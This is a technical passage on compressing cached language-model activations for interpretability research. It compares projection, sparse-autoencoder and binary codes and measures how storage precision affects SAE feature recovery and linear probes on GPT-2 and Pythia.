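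The distances that the projection preserves may not be very informative. If one channel is hundreds of times larger than the rest, the distance between two activations depends mostly on their difference in that channel. Standardizing the channels before projecting would give the others more influence.

### Projection for a single classifier

A linear classifier needs much less than the lemma guarantees. It predicts each example's class from the sign of a score $w \cdot x + b$, so the projection has to preserve only one inner product per example rather than the distance between every pair. An error in the score matters only if it changes the sign, and a classifier can tolerate a few wrong signs. A classifier trained on the projected vectors can also learn weights that suit them.

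The size of these errors is easiest to see for OPORP, short for "one permutation + one random projection". *OPORP* (Li and Li, 2023) introduced the method to shrink the vectors that search and recommendation systems store. The software shuffles the $d$ channels into a fixed random order, multiplies each by a fixed random sign, cuts the result into $k$ bins of equal length, and adds up the values in each bin. This takes about $d$ additions per vector instead of $k \times d$ multiplications, and requires storing only one permutation and one list of signs.

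After scaling the short vectors to length 1, their inner product estimates the cosine $\rho$ between the original vectors. Li and Li show that the variance of the estimate is essentially

$$\frac{d-k}{d-1} \cdot \frac{1}{k}\left[(1-\rho^2)^2 - 2A\right]$$

where $A \ge 0$ depends on the data. The random signs matter here. Multiplying by normally distributed numbers instead would add an error that does not shrink as $k$ grows.

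For 4,096 channels and 64 bins, the standard error of the estimated cosine is at most about 0.12 when the true cosine is near zero, and 0.02 when it is 0.9. Suppose a classifier's weight vector has a cosine of 0.3 with examples of one class and −0.3 with examples of the other. The projection would rarely change the sign of a cosine. If the cosines were ±0.05, it would change about a third of the signs. A projection that works for one property may therefore fail for another, and a researcher who has kept only the short vectors cannot check them against the original activations.

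*HIVE* (Zhao, Yu and Zhao, 2026) uses OPORP to store activations for detecting hallucinations in diffusion language models. These models generate an answer by revising many token positions over a series of denoising steps, so each answer produces activations at every step, layer and position. At each of the last eight steps, HIVE keeps activations for the last token and up to 16 tokens that have just changed. It projects each token's activation at every layer to 64 fp16 numbers, using one fixed OPORP map per layer.

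Each stored vector takes 128 bytes, compared with 8,192 for 4,096 channels in fp16. For a model with 32 layers, an answer takes up to $8 \times 32 \times 17 \times 128$ bytes, or about 0.56 MB. The largest dataset has 88,966 questions, so its cache is about 50 GB. Storing all 4,096 channels for the same tokens, steps and layers would take about 3.2 TB.

A small network selects the 16 most informative combinations of step and layer for each answer. A second language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, receives them as extra input before the text of the question and answer, and predicts whether the answer is wrong. Zhao and colleagues tested HIVE on two diffusion models and three question-answering datasets. Its AUROC, the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher hallucination score than a correct one, was between 85.7% and 92.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained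 on the text alone, its AUROC was 1.7 to 4.6 percentage points lower in every setting.

The projected vectors carried useful information. For the model Dream-7B on the TriviaQA dataset, a probe given only these vectors scored 84.8%, the text-only verifier 88.5%, and the full system 92.4%. When the vectors were mismatched with the answers, the full system's score fell to 88.6%, so the extra input positions alone did not explain the gain.

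None of these experiments compared 64 dimensions with the full vectors. Every ablation of HIVE used the same projection, so the projection may have lowered the scores by several points or not at all. A baseline probe on the model's average representation of the answer, apparently at full width, reached 88.8% in the same setting, while HIVE's own probe reached 84.8%. But the two probes also differ in their tokens and training, so the width of their inputs may not explain the gap. The results also come from single training runs, and an automatic judge supplied the labels.

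### Sparse autoencoder codes

Another way to store an activation is to run it through a trained SAE and keep only the index and value of each active feature. The SAE's decoder can rebuild an approximation of the activation from these.

Yeung's SAE for GPT-2 small has 12,288 features, of which 32 are active on each token. Each active feature's index fits in two bytes and its fp16 value takes another two, so the code takes $32 \times (2 + 2) = 128$ bytes per token.

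| Format for GPT-2 small | Bytes per token | Reduction from fp16 |
|---|---|---|
| fp16 | 1,536 | – |
| PCA or random projection, 256 numbers in fp16 | 512 | 3.0 times |
| Standardized 4-bit | 388 | 4.0 times |
| SAE code, 32 active features | 128 | 12 times |

The decoder adds about 19 MB in fp16, regardless of the text's length. An index into 12,288 features needs only 14 bits, so packing the indices tightly and storing the values in 8 bits could reduce each token's code to about 88 bytes plus a scale. If the number of active features varies, as in a JumpReLU SAE, each token also needs a count.

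The size of the code depends on the number of active features rather than the model's width, so the savings could be larger for wider models. With 32 active features, a Llama-3.1-8B activation would shrink from 8,192 bytes to 128, although an SAE for a larger model may need more active features to reach the same accuracy.

Yeung's SAE leaves 13.55% of the variance unexplained even when its input is uncompressed, so its typical reconstruction error is about 37% of an activation's distance from the mean. A larger dictionary, more active features or longer training could reduce this error.

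Training the SAE also requires dense activations. A researcher can train it on part of the text, then run the model on the rest and save only the codes.

### Binary codes

A binary autoencoder stores only which features are on, not their values. In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained such networks on activations from Llama-3.2-1B. The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix and replaces each entry of the result with 1 if it is at least zero and with 0 otherwise. The decoder multiplies these bits by a second matrix and adds a fixed vector.

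With four bits for each of the model's 2,048 channels, the plain code has 8,192 bits, or 1,024 bytes. The training objective allows a much smaller file, because it penalises bits that are hard to predict and bits that vary together. Most bits then take their usual value on most tokens, and the software has to record only the exceptions:

1. Average each bit over the whole set of activations, and round the average to find its usual value.
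2. For each token, store the indices of the bits that differ from their usual values.
3. To read the activation back, start from the usual values, flip the stored bits and run the decoder.

These steps restore the bits exactly, so all the error comes from the autoencoder. Cho and colleagues reduced 16,713 MB of activations to between 141 and 270 MB, including the autoencoder, a factor of 62 to 119. The autoencoder has about 34 million parameters, or 134 MB if stored in 32 bits, so it may account for most of the smallest file. In a larger cache, it would add fewer bytes per token.

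The average cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed activations was only 0.68 to 0.86, depending on the layer and training settings. Weakening the penalty on unpredictable bits improved similarity at all four layers but made the files larger. At layer 14, similarity rose from 0.82 to 0.86 while the file grew from 178 to 270 MB.

Even with the best possible rescaling, a cosine similarity of 0.86 corresponds to a relative error of about 51%, and 0.68 to about 73%. Naive 4-bit storage of GPT-2 activations had an error of 45.5%, though the models and layers differ. Cosine similarity does not depend on a vector's length, so Cho and colleagues' explanation for the low values, that the training loss ignores "radial information", is doubtful. They present compression as a potential application and expect reliable storage to need a different training objective.

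### What a code leaves out

Storing an activation $x$ as a learned code keeps only the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and loses the residual $x - \hat{x}$. If the dictionary has no entry for a rare concept, the code doesn't record that concept separately. A TopK SAE with $k = 32$ can also omit a feature that is in its dictionary, on any token where 32 other features are stronger.

These gaps affect every later analysis. A probe trained on reconstructions may miss a property that the original activations contained, so its failure would not be evidence that the model lacks that property. Training a better SAE on the reconstructions runs into the same limit, because each reconstruction is a sum of entries from the old dictionary. Storing the residual as well would fill the gaps, but in standardized 4-bit form it takes another 388 bytes per token. The total would be 516 bytes, a third more than storing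 the activation alone in 4 bits.

The code is enough to answer many questions about the features themselves. With document and position labels, a researcher can look up the tokens on which a feature is strongest, count how often it is active, find features that occur together, or compare two collections of text. Feature activations can also be used as inputs to a classifier. Binary codes support most of these uses, but they cannot rank tokens by how strongly a feature is active.

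Some codes can also be used to compute steering vectors. Cho and colleagues averaged the binary codes of two sets of 512 prompts, subtracted one average from the other, kept the 256 largest differences and decoded them into a steering vector. Steering this way doesn't test whether a model behaves normally when whole reconstructions replace its activations.

Researchers who store the token IDs with the codes can rerun the model on the relevant text if the dictionary lacks something they need.

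## Does a compressed cache change the features a sparse autoencoder learns?

Training an SAE on a compressed cache changes many of its features, but so does retraining it on the original cache with a new random seed. A codec's effect is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it to the effect of a new seed. In Yeung's experiments on two small models, naive 4-bit storage changed more features than a new seed did, while 8-bit storage and 4-bit storage with standardized channels changed fewer.

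### Why SAEs trained on the same data differ

A random seed sets an SAE's starting weights and usually also the order in which it sees the activations. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the outputs of one MLP block in Pythia-160M. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. Because features have no fixed order, Paulo and Belrose paired them one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. They matched encoder and decoder directions separately, and counted a feature as shared if both matches gave the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

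Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced it. TopK SAEs overlapped less than SAEs trained with the older penalty on the sum of feature activations. Automatic descriptions of some features without a partner accurately predicted where those features were active, so they still had clear meanings.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each on a billion tokens, to measure how often features recur. They compared the features of one SAE with those of the other 95, counting decoder directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as a match. About 52% of the features had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. With 10 billion training tokens, the unstable share levelled off at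 about 8%.

The unstable features were active less often than the stable ones and responded more often to surface patterns such as word fragments and capital letters. Removing the unstable features barely affected the SAE's reconstructions. As a group, though, they spanned nearly the same subspace in every SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that several sets of directions can describe such a subspace about equally well, as many pairs of axes can describe a plane, and that the seed determines which set the SAE learns. They reproduced the effect with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a common plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every SAE. This mechanism is therefore enough to produce the effect, though other causes may contribute in real models.

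The features an SAE learns vary with its random seed, so simply comparing one SAE trained on uncompressed activations with another trained on compressed activations is misleading. Suppose 60% of the features differ between an SAE trained on fp32 activations and one trained on 4-bit activations. If two fp32 SAEs with different seeds differ in 77% of their features, the 60% is no evidence that 4-bit storage destroyed anything.

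### The retraining test and its two controls

Yeung made every compressed GPT-2 cache from one fp32 recording of 20 million tokens at layer 6. The seed alone determined the starting weights and the order of the tokens, so the training of two SAEs with the same seed differed only in the stored numbers. Each TopK SAE (12,288 features, 32 active per token) trained for 8,000 steps on batches of 4,096 activations, about 33 million in total, or 1.6 passes over the cache.

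To compare two SAEs, Yeung ran both on fp32 activations from 500,000 new tokens. Yeung then matched each feature of the reference SAE, which had trained on the fp32 cache, to the feature in the other SAE whose activations correlated best with its own over those tokens. A feature counted as retained if this correlation exceeded 0.9.

The count covers only features active on more than 0.1% of tokens, about 4,900 of the 12,288, because correlations for rarer features are unreliable. It therefore excludes the rarest features, which are a large part of the reason for training SAEs on so much text.

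Two controls give the percentages a scale:

- **Ceiling:** Training again with the same seed and the same stored bytes reproduced the SAE exactly, so 100% of the features survived. Any loss at the same seed must come from the change to the cache.
- **Floor:** Training again on the same fp32 cache with a new seed retained 23.0% of the features, with almost no variation across three pairs of seeds. Changing the starting weights but not the token order gave 23.3%.

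The floor depends on how a match is defined. If a correlation of 0.7 is enough, retraining with a new seed retains 59.4% of the features. With weight-based matching like that of Paulo and Belrose, the figure is 30.6%. The percentages below compare codecs with the floor, but they do not measure what share of the model's "true" features an SAE has found.

### Results on GPT-2 small

The table orders the formats by the share of features they retain. Figures with a ± are averages over three seeds, and the ± is half the difference between the highest and lowest values. The other figures come from single runs, and Yeung treats single runs within 2 percentage points of each other as tied.

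| Cache used for training | Features retained | Seed-stable features retained |
|---|---|---|
| fp16 | 59.3 ± 1.1% | 95.7% |
| bf16 | 55.6% | 93.3% |
| 8-bit, standardized and rotated | 52.7 ± 1.1% | 94.2% |
| 8-bit, naive | 46.6% | 91.5% |
| 6-bit, standardized and rotated | 45.9 ± 0.7% | 92.1% |
| 4-bit, standardized | 38.0 ± 0.9% | – |
| 4-bit, standardized and rotated | 37.7 ± 0.3% | 88.8% |
| 4-bit, 16 channels in fp16 | 37.6% | 91.2% |
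| fp32 with a new seed (the floor) | 23.0 ± 0.1% | – |
| 4-bit, naive | 16.0 ± 0.3% | 58.9% |
| PCA, 256 dimensions | 7.8% | 34.8% |
| Random projection, 256 dimensions | 2.8% | 16.3% |

Standardizing the channels raises the share that 4-bit storage retains from 16% to 38%. The rotation makes no detectable difference. PCA and random projection do worst, which is expected because both remove the same directions from every token.

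The last column covers the 774 stable features, which reappeared in both of the other fp32 SAEs. The codecs above the floor retained 89% to 96% of these but only 27% to 54% of the rest, so most of the features they lost would probably have disappeared with a new seed too. Naive 4-bit storage lost 41% of the stable features.

Naive 4-bit storage also tends to lose the same features across seeds. Three SAEs were trained on its cache with different seeds, and 24.2% of the stable features were missing from all three. For standardized and rotated storage, the figure was 0.9% at 4 bits and 0.13% at 8 bits. A researcher who trains several SAEs on a well-compressed cache can therefore expect to find nearly every stable feature in at least one of them.

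An SAE trained on a compressed cache starts from the same weights as the reference SAE, while the SAE with a new seed does not, so even a harmful codec could score above the floor. To remove this advantage, Yeung also compared SAEs that differed from the reference in both seed and cache. These SAEs matched 24.5% of the reference features with rotated 8-bit storage, 23.5% with rotated 4-bit storage and 14.2% with naive 4-bit storage.

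The first two figures are about the same as the floor, so an SAE trained on either cache resembled the reference about as much as a second fp32 SAE would. This is better evidence for 4-bit storage than the 38%, although each figure comes from a single run.

### Results on Pythia-1.4B

Yeung repeated the test on two layers of Pythia-1.4B, which has 11 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. Each cache held 10 million tokens, and training ran for 6,000 steps.

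| Cache used for training | GPT-2 small, layer 6 | Pythia, layer 8 | Pythia, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, standardized and rotated | 52.7% | 43.0% | 38.4% |
| 8-bit, naive | 46.6% | 32.9% | 27.7% |
| 4-bit, standardized and rotated | 37.7% | 25.8% | 26.1% |
| New seed (the floor) | 23.0% | 15.7% | 18.4% |
| 4-bit, naive | 16.0% | 2.8% | 0.8% |

The codecs rank in nearly the same order at all three sites, but the percentages vary too much to apply from one site to another. Naive 4-bit storage did much worse on Pythia, where it retained 13.7% of the seed-stable features at layer 8 and 5.1% at layer 16.

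The Pythia results come from one seed per codec, and their losses are relative to activations from a bf16 forward pass, which fp16 can store exactly. Standardization without rotation was tested only on GPT-2, so the advice to skip the rotation at 4 bits is based on one layer of one model.

### The effect of a bf16 forward pass

Many projects run the model in 16 bits, which changes the activations before they are stored. The OpenMOSS SAE training guide strongly recommends 16-bit precision, and the Llama Scope team used bf16 throughout. To see how running the model in bf16 affects the features, Yeung ran GPT-2 small in bf16, stored the activations in fp32 and trained SAEs on them.

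SAEs trained on activations from the bf16 pass retained 49.7% to 51.2% of the features across three seeds, compared with 51.6% to 53.8% for rotated 8-bit storage of fp32 activations. When compared seed by seed, retention was 1.8 to 3.0 percentage points lower with the bf16 pass. With three times as much training, the gap was 0.9 points in a single pair of runs, which counts as a tie.

The loss is about what one would expect from the size of the error. The bf16 pass changed the activations by 0.98%, and random noise of 1% preserved 51.2% of the features. The bf16 pass and rotated 8-bit storage also preserved the same share of seed-stable features, 94.2%. Anyone who accepts a bf16 forward pass has already accepted a change about as large as 8-bit storage would make.

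The loss matters only if the fp32 activations are the right reference, and they aren't for a model that users run in bf16.

### Why tiny changes alter so many features

Storing activations in fp16 changes them by only 0.02%, yet the retrained SAE loses about four in ten features. Yeung tried much smaller changes to see when the loss would disappear. Yeung moved 15,335 of the cache's 15 billion fp32 values, about one in a million, to the next number the format can represent. This step, called one ulp ("unit in the last place"), is the smallest possible change to an fp32 number. The SAE trained on this cache retained only 70.5% of the features.

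| Change to the fp32 cache | Relative error | Features retained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| One ulp on 1 value | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 99.98% |
| One ulp on 77 values | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 69.9% |
| One ulp on 15,335 values | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 70.5% |
| Noise on every value | 10⁻⁷ | 66.0% |
| Noise on every value | 10⁻⁴ | 60.6% |
| fp16 storage | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 60.6% |
| Noise on every value | 10⁻² | 51.2% |
| Standardized 4-bit storage | 10⁻¹ | 38.0% |

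All of these figures come from the same seed. Going from noise of 10⁻⁷ to fp16 storage increases the error by a factor of 2,000 but lowers the retained share by only five percentage points, though larger errors have a clearer effect.

Most of the features counted as missing had shifted rather than disappeared. When the correlation required for a match is lowered to 0.7, the SAE trained with one value in a million changed retains 89.8% of the features, up from 70.5%.

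Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a tiny difference can grow, as also happens in other neural networks. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, changed one starting weight of an image classifier by the smallest possible amount. Over many runs, the final accuracy varied about as much as with entirely new starting weights. The SAEs were less sensitive, since even adding noise to every value preserved far more features than changing the seed did.

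The table also contains a puzzle. Changing one value did almost nothing, while changing 77 values cost 30% of the features, even though the relative error was about the same. Yeung investigated by copying a training run, making one small change to the copy's data at a chosen step, and then continuing on the same batches as the original. Noise of 10⁻⁷ had these effects:

| When the noise entered training | Features retained |
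|---|---|
| Every batch | 66.0% |
| First batch only | 64.7% |
| Step 4,000 only | 99.9% |
| Step 6,000 only | 100% |

One slightly altered batch at the start did as much damage as the same noise throughout. Halfway through training, it did almost none.

Timing also explains why a difference in a single value had little effect. Training read that value twice, at steps 112 and 4,970. The first reading altered the weights, but by step 130 they matched the original run's again, presumably because rounding had erased the difference. The lasting change most likely came from the second reading, which was too late to matter much. When 77 values differ, training reads one of them about every 63 steps, so there are many early chances to cause a lasting change.

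In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) describe a similar pattern in other networks, where very small changes during an early "chaotic" phase reliably make otherwise identical training runs diverge, but the effect fades quickly. Summers and Dinneen found a slower decline. Their classifiers varied nearly as much when randomness entered only after 50 of 500 passes over the data. Yeung tested no point between the first step and the halfway mark, so the SAE's sensitive period could be short or fairly long. Yeung's timing experiment also used only one seed, and the first batch sets the starting value of the decoder's bias, so part of that batch's effect may come from a different starting point.

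Most of the 40% loss measured with fp16 appears even when the cache is almost perfect, so it does not mean that fp16 destroyed 40% of the features. A more realistic scale runs from the floor of 23% to the 66–70% that remains after the smallest changes. On that scale, standardized 4-bit storage is about a third of the way up and rotated 8-bit storage about two thirds. Yeung advises against subtracting the 30% loss seen with an almost perfect cache from a codec's loss, because the two effects may not add up.

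### What cheaper tests can and cannot predict

Retraining an SAE takes a lot of compute, so a quick measurement that could replace it would be useful. The frozen-SAE test passes the original and compressed activations through one existing SAE and correlates each feature's two sets of activations. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) used this test on models whose weights were stored in fewer bits. It counted a feature as surviving if its correlation was above 0.9 and as damaged if it was below 0.5. With 7-bit weights, Gemma-2-2B predicted text slightly better than the original model, but 18.7% of the features had correlations below 0.9.

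Yeung applied the test to activation caches. The table compares that test with the retraining test on GPT-2 small. "Variance unexplained" is the reconstruction error of the retrained SAE.

| Cache | Mean frozen correlation | Features above 0.9 in the frozen SAE | Variance unexplained | Features retained after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp16 | 0.99997 | 100% | 13.55% | 59.3% |
| 8-bit, standardized and rotated | 0.9992 | 100% | 13.56% | 52.7% |
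| 4-bit, standardized and rotated | 0.985 | 100% | 13.59% | 37.7% |
| 4-bit, naive | 0.840 | 36.7% | 19.68% | 16.0% |
| PCA, 256 dimensions | 0.810 | 37.2% | 36.40% | 7.8% |
| Random projection, 256 dimensions | 0.580 | 4.6% | 86.26% | 2.8% |

Ranking the codecs by mean frozen correlation gives almost the same order as retraining does, with a rank correlation of 0.982 across 15 versions of the GPT-2 cache. Plain relative error does about as well, at 0.979, and requires no SAE. Either is good enough for choosing between two similar codecs.

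Neither frozen correlation nor a measure of distance between caches can predict how many features will survive retraining. Rotated 8-bit storage had a mean frozen correlation of 0.9992 at all three sites, but the retrained SAEs kept 54%, 43% and 38% of the features. A measure of distance also can't be calibrated against a new seed, because changing the seed changes 77% of the features but leaves the cache untouched, so the distance is zero.

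Reconstruction error is even less informative, since it exposes the three failed codecs but barely separates the others. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* when they varied the amount of training data instead of its precision. On Gemma-2-2B, TopK-style SAEs trained on 5 million activations preserved the model's predictions almost as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of their features matched by a strict criterion. With 50 million activations, the share was 29%.

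The frozen-SAE test is the right one for researchers who only run existing SAEs on a cache. They need the same SAE to produce the same feature activations, and because they don't train SAEs, training instability doesn't affect their results. Storage in fp16, 6-bit and well-designed 4-bit formats kept at least 99.9% of the features above 0.9 on GPT-2.

The test works best on the SAE that the researcher plans to use, because the errors depend on it. A TopK SAE keeps only the largest activations, so a small error can push a feature that barely made the top 32 below its nearest rival and set its activation to zero. Yeung used the typical size of the storage errors and the margins between competing features to predict which features would change most, with a median rank correlation of 0.98 for codecs whose errors resemble noise. A JumpReLU SAE uses thresholds instead, so different features will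 be sensitive to storage errors. Correlation is also unaffected by changes of scale, so anyone who needs exact activation values would need to compare those as well.

### Do matched features have the same effect?

Two features can be active on the same tokens and still affect the model differently. To test for this, Yeung sampled 300 features from the fp32 SAE and found the 32 tokens on which each was strongest. Yeung then subtracted each feature's contribution from the residual stream at those tokens, recorded how the model's next-token predictions changed, and did the same with the feature's best match from each retrained SAE. A pair counted as having the same effect if the two changes in log-probability had a cosine similarity above 0.9.

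| Second SAE | Pairs with the same effect | Share among pairs that correlate above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One ulp on a millionth of the values | 79.7% | 94.5% |
| fp16 | 68.0% | 89.5% |
| Standardized 4-bit | 38.7% | 73.3% |
| New seed | 23.0% | 59.0% |
| Naive 4-bit | 12.7% | 46.8% |

By this measure, standardized 4-bit storage is again better than a new seed, by 15.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.5 to 20.8). The ranking of the codecs does not depend on counting correlations.

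In the last column, only 59% of the features that count as retained with a new seed had the same effect on the model's predictions. A correlation above 0.9 therefore does not guarantee that two features are interchangeable, and a researcher who wants to use a particular feature to change a model's behaviour should test its effect directly.

Yeung also tested whether the lost features had merely been split up or recombined, in which case several features of the new SAE should together reconstruct a lost feature's activations. Sets of four features could reconstruct only 12% to 15% of the lost features, whether the cause was a one-ulp change, fp16, standardized 4-bit storage or a new seed. As a group, however, the lost features occupied nearly the same subspace as the unmatched features of the new SAE, which fits the explanation from Gerasimov and colleagues. With naive 4-bit storage, only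 8.5% of the lost features could be reconstructed, and the subspaces overlapped less.

These results suggest that a good codec causes the same kind of change in the learned features as a new training seed, so the change between seeds is a fair unit for measuring a codec's effect. Naive 4-bit storage causes additional damage.

### How far the 4-bit result extends

The evidence supports standardized 4-bit storage for TopK SAEs on small models with short training runs. Real projects train for much longer, and the effect of compression relative to that of a new seed changes as training continues.

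| Activations seen in training | New seed | fp16 | Standardized 4-bit | Naive 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 million | 23.0% | 60.6% | 38.0% | 15.6% |
| 98 million | 33.3% | 49.2% | 38.7% | 16.3% |
| 328 million | 42.3% | 50.6% | 46.3% (with rotation) | 16.5% |

At ten times the original training, 4-bit storage is only four points above the floor. fp16 has also moved closer to the floor, although its error is tiny. Even a harmless codec should approach the floor with longer training, because SAEs with different seeds become more alike and small differences between SAEs with the same seed have more time to grow.

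The gap between fp16 and 4-bit storage is a better guide, and it shrank from about 23 points to about 4 with longer training. Among the 774 most stable features at each training length, it shrank from 7.0 points to 1.6. There is no sign here that 4-bit storage becomes more harmful with longer training. However, the Gemma Scope team trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion activations, at least 12 times as many as the longest of these runs used.

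The margin over a new seed also depends on which features are counted. In the main GPT-2 comparison, rotated 4-bit storage retained 1.63 times as many features as a new seed, but only 1.13 times as many among the 201 features active on more than 2% of tokens. Naive 4-bit storage retained fewer features than a new seed at every correlation threshold and every site.

The test was inconclusive for JumpReLU SAEs, the type that Gemma Scope uses. On GPT-2, fp16 retained 26.4% of the features, rotated 4-bit storage 26.1% and rotated 8-bit storage 25.3%, with a floor of about 24%. These figures are too close to rank the codecs. About a third of the features were never active, which suggests that the SAEs were poorly trained. Gerasimov and colleagues found JumpReLU SAEs more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs when both were trained on a billion tokens, so a longer run might give a clearer answer.

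The experiments cover only the residual stream of two small, older models. They do not include fp8, block-scaled formats, or models with extreme massive activations, such as Gemma 3, whose activations are harder to store in 4 bits.

These results come from a preprint by a single author, Yeung, who released the code and repeated part of the GPT-2 experiment on different hardware, where the floor was 22.8% and rotated 4-bit storage retained 37.1%. There appears to be no independent replication. The nearest related work, Goodfire's *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* (by chanind-goodfire), tested eleven ways of lowering the precision of SAE training on Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-3B. Training worked well at low precision as long as the precision of the optimizer's stored state was not reduced. Those experiments lowered the precision of the training arithmetic, so they do not confirm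 the results for compressed caches.

### Calibrating a codec for another model

Because the percentages do not carry over, a team that wants to compress a cache for a new model or layer needs its own floor and ceiling. Yeung's procedure assumes that the team has already trained one reference SAE:

1. Record one master cache and make every compressed version from it. Let the seed alone determine the token order.
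2. Train again with the same seed and the same bytes to find the ceiling. If the hardware or software introduces randomness, the result will be below 100%, and the team should judge codecs against that lower figure.
3. Train on the original cache with two new seeds. Together with the reference SAE, they give three pairs, whose average is the floor.
4. Train once on a cache with a millionth of its values changed by one ulp. This shows how much of a codec's apparent loss comes from the sensitivity of training.
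5. Compare the cache with itself. The correlation must be exactly 1.
6. Shift one copy by a single token and compare again. The correlation must collapse. In Yeung's tests it fell to between 0.15 and 0.38.

The last two checks catch different mistakes. Comparing a cache with itself reveals randomness in the software, but a faulty program that always reports high agreement would pass this check. Comparing the cache with the shifted copy exposes that fault.

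The calibration takes four training runs and two evaluation passes, regardless of how many codecs the team compares, plus one run per codec. On Yeung's laptop, four runs on GPT-2 small would take a little under four hours. For an SAE that needs billions of activations, four extra runs take a lot of compute, although a team that already trains with several seeds can measure the floor without extra runs. Shorter calibration runs take less compute, but the floor nearly doubled between 33 million and 328 million activations, so a short calibration can rank the codecs but can't give the percentages to expect from the full run.

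## Does a compressed cache change the results of probes?

Compression harms probes less than it harms SAE training. In Yeung's tests, probes trained on 8-bit activations and on standardized, rotated 4-bit activations were as accurate as those trained on fp32 activations, while naive 4-bit storage lowered accuracy by about six percentage points. PCA barely lowered accuracy on one of two tasks, but it changed the probe's weights a great deal.

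### How storage error reaches a probe's score

A linear probe classifies an activation $x$ by the sign of its score, $w \cdot x + b$. If the cache returns $x + e$ instead of $x$, the score changes by

$$\big(w \cdot (x+e) + b\big) - \big(w \cdot x + b\big) = w \cdot e$$

Only the part of the error that lies along $w$ affects the prediction. Rounding produces hundreds of small errors with different signs, and most of them cancel in the dot product with $w$.

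Suppose an activation has 768 channels with values of around 1, and storage adds an error of about 0.1 to each. The relative error is 10%, about the same as for standardized 4-bit storage. If $w$ has length 1 and the errors are independent and average to zero, the score typically changes by 0.1. Suppose also that scores average 2 for positive examples and −2 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 1. A change of 0.1 can reverse the verdict on an example with a score of 0.05, but not on one with a score of 1.5. About 0.4% of all verdicts change, but accuracy falls by only 0.05 points from 97.7%, because many of the changes correct earlier mistakes.

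Suppose a different codec stores everything exactly except the component along $w$, which it sets to zero. Its relative error is only 8%, but the probe now gives every example the same score, so it can do no better than guess. Training a new probe on this cache helps only if some other direction also separates the classes.

Naive 4-bit storage has some of this second problem, because in every channel that it rounds to zero, the error is $-x_j$ and so depends on the signal. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) applied either this error or random noise of the same size in each channel to the residual stream at one block, in models from four families. The models kept far more of their ability to use information from their context with the random noise than with the 4-bit error. The experiment measured the models' own performance,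 but a probe that relies on small channels should be affected in the same way.

### Probes trained on compressed text activations

Yeung tested probes on two standard datasets. SST-2 contains short extracts from film reviews, which the probe must classify as positive or negative, and AG News contains news articles on four topics. Yeung compared the probe for each codec with one trained on fp32 activations, measuring the change in accuracy and the cosine similarity between the two learned directions. The codecs are the same as in the GPT-2 experiments, so the probed model is presumably GPT-2 small.

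A probe's weights also depend on its training examples, so these comparisons also need a baseline for how much the weights change when only the examples change. Yeung measured this by resampling the data in seven splits. The last row of the table gives the average change.

| Cache | SST-2, accuracy change | SST-2, cosine | AG News, accuracy change | AG News, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp16 | +0.11 points | 1.000 | −0.01 points | 1.000 |
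| 8-bit, standardized and rotated | 0.00 | 1.000 | 0.00 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit, standardized and rotated | +0.11 | 0.949 | +0.04 | 0.968 |
| 4-bit, 16 channels in fp16 | −0.80 | 0.778 | −0.17 | 0.937 |
| 4-bit, naive | −6.08 | 0.489 | −5.54 | 0.524 |
| PCA, 256 dimensions | −0.46 | 0.500 | −1.62 | 0.547 |
| Resampled data (the floor) | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.77 |

Standardizing and rotating activations before storing them in 4 bits changed the probe's direction much less than resampling the data did, and it did not lower accuracy. Naive 8-bit storage also passed both tests on both tasks, with cosines of at least 0.99, although it had lost more SAE features than the rotated version. The simplest 8-bit format therefore seems good enough for probes.

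The standard SST-2 validation set has 872 examples, so a change of 0.11 points in accuracy is a single example. PCA's loss is only four examples, but the loss from naive 4-bit storage is about 53, which is too many to dismiss.

Keeping 16 outlier channels in fp16 narrowly failed one test, on SST-2, where its cosine was 0.778 and the lowest from any resampled split was 0.788. This may be because the codec uses the same step size for all the remaining channels, which is too coarse for channels with little variation. Standardization avoids this problem. Yeung did not train probes on standardized 4-bit activations without the rotation, but they would probably do about as well as with it, since the rotation made no detectable difference to SAEs.

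### Why accuracy can hide a changed direction

On SST-2, compression reduced the PCA probe's accuracy by less than resampling typically does, but it turned the probe's direction by 60 degrees (a cosine of 0.50). A researcher who checked only accuracy would have accepted the codec.

Both results can hold because very different weights can produce nearly the same scores. If the activations hardly vary along some direction, the probe's weight along that direction has almost no effect on its predictions. PCA discards these directions, so the probe can lose its weights there and still classify nearly every example as before.

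Some of the fall in cosine also comes simply from removing dimensions. If the fp32 probe's weights are spread evenly over 768 dimensions, only a third of their squared length lies in the 256 dimensions that PCA keeps. No direction within those 256 dimensions can then have a cosine above $\sqrt{1/3}$, or 0.58, with the original. The measured values of 0.50 and 0.55 are close to this limit, so they may be low mostly because PCA dropped 512 dimensions. Correlating the two probes' scores on the same examples would test more directly whether they detect the same thing.

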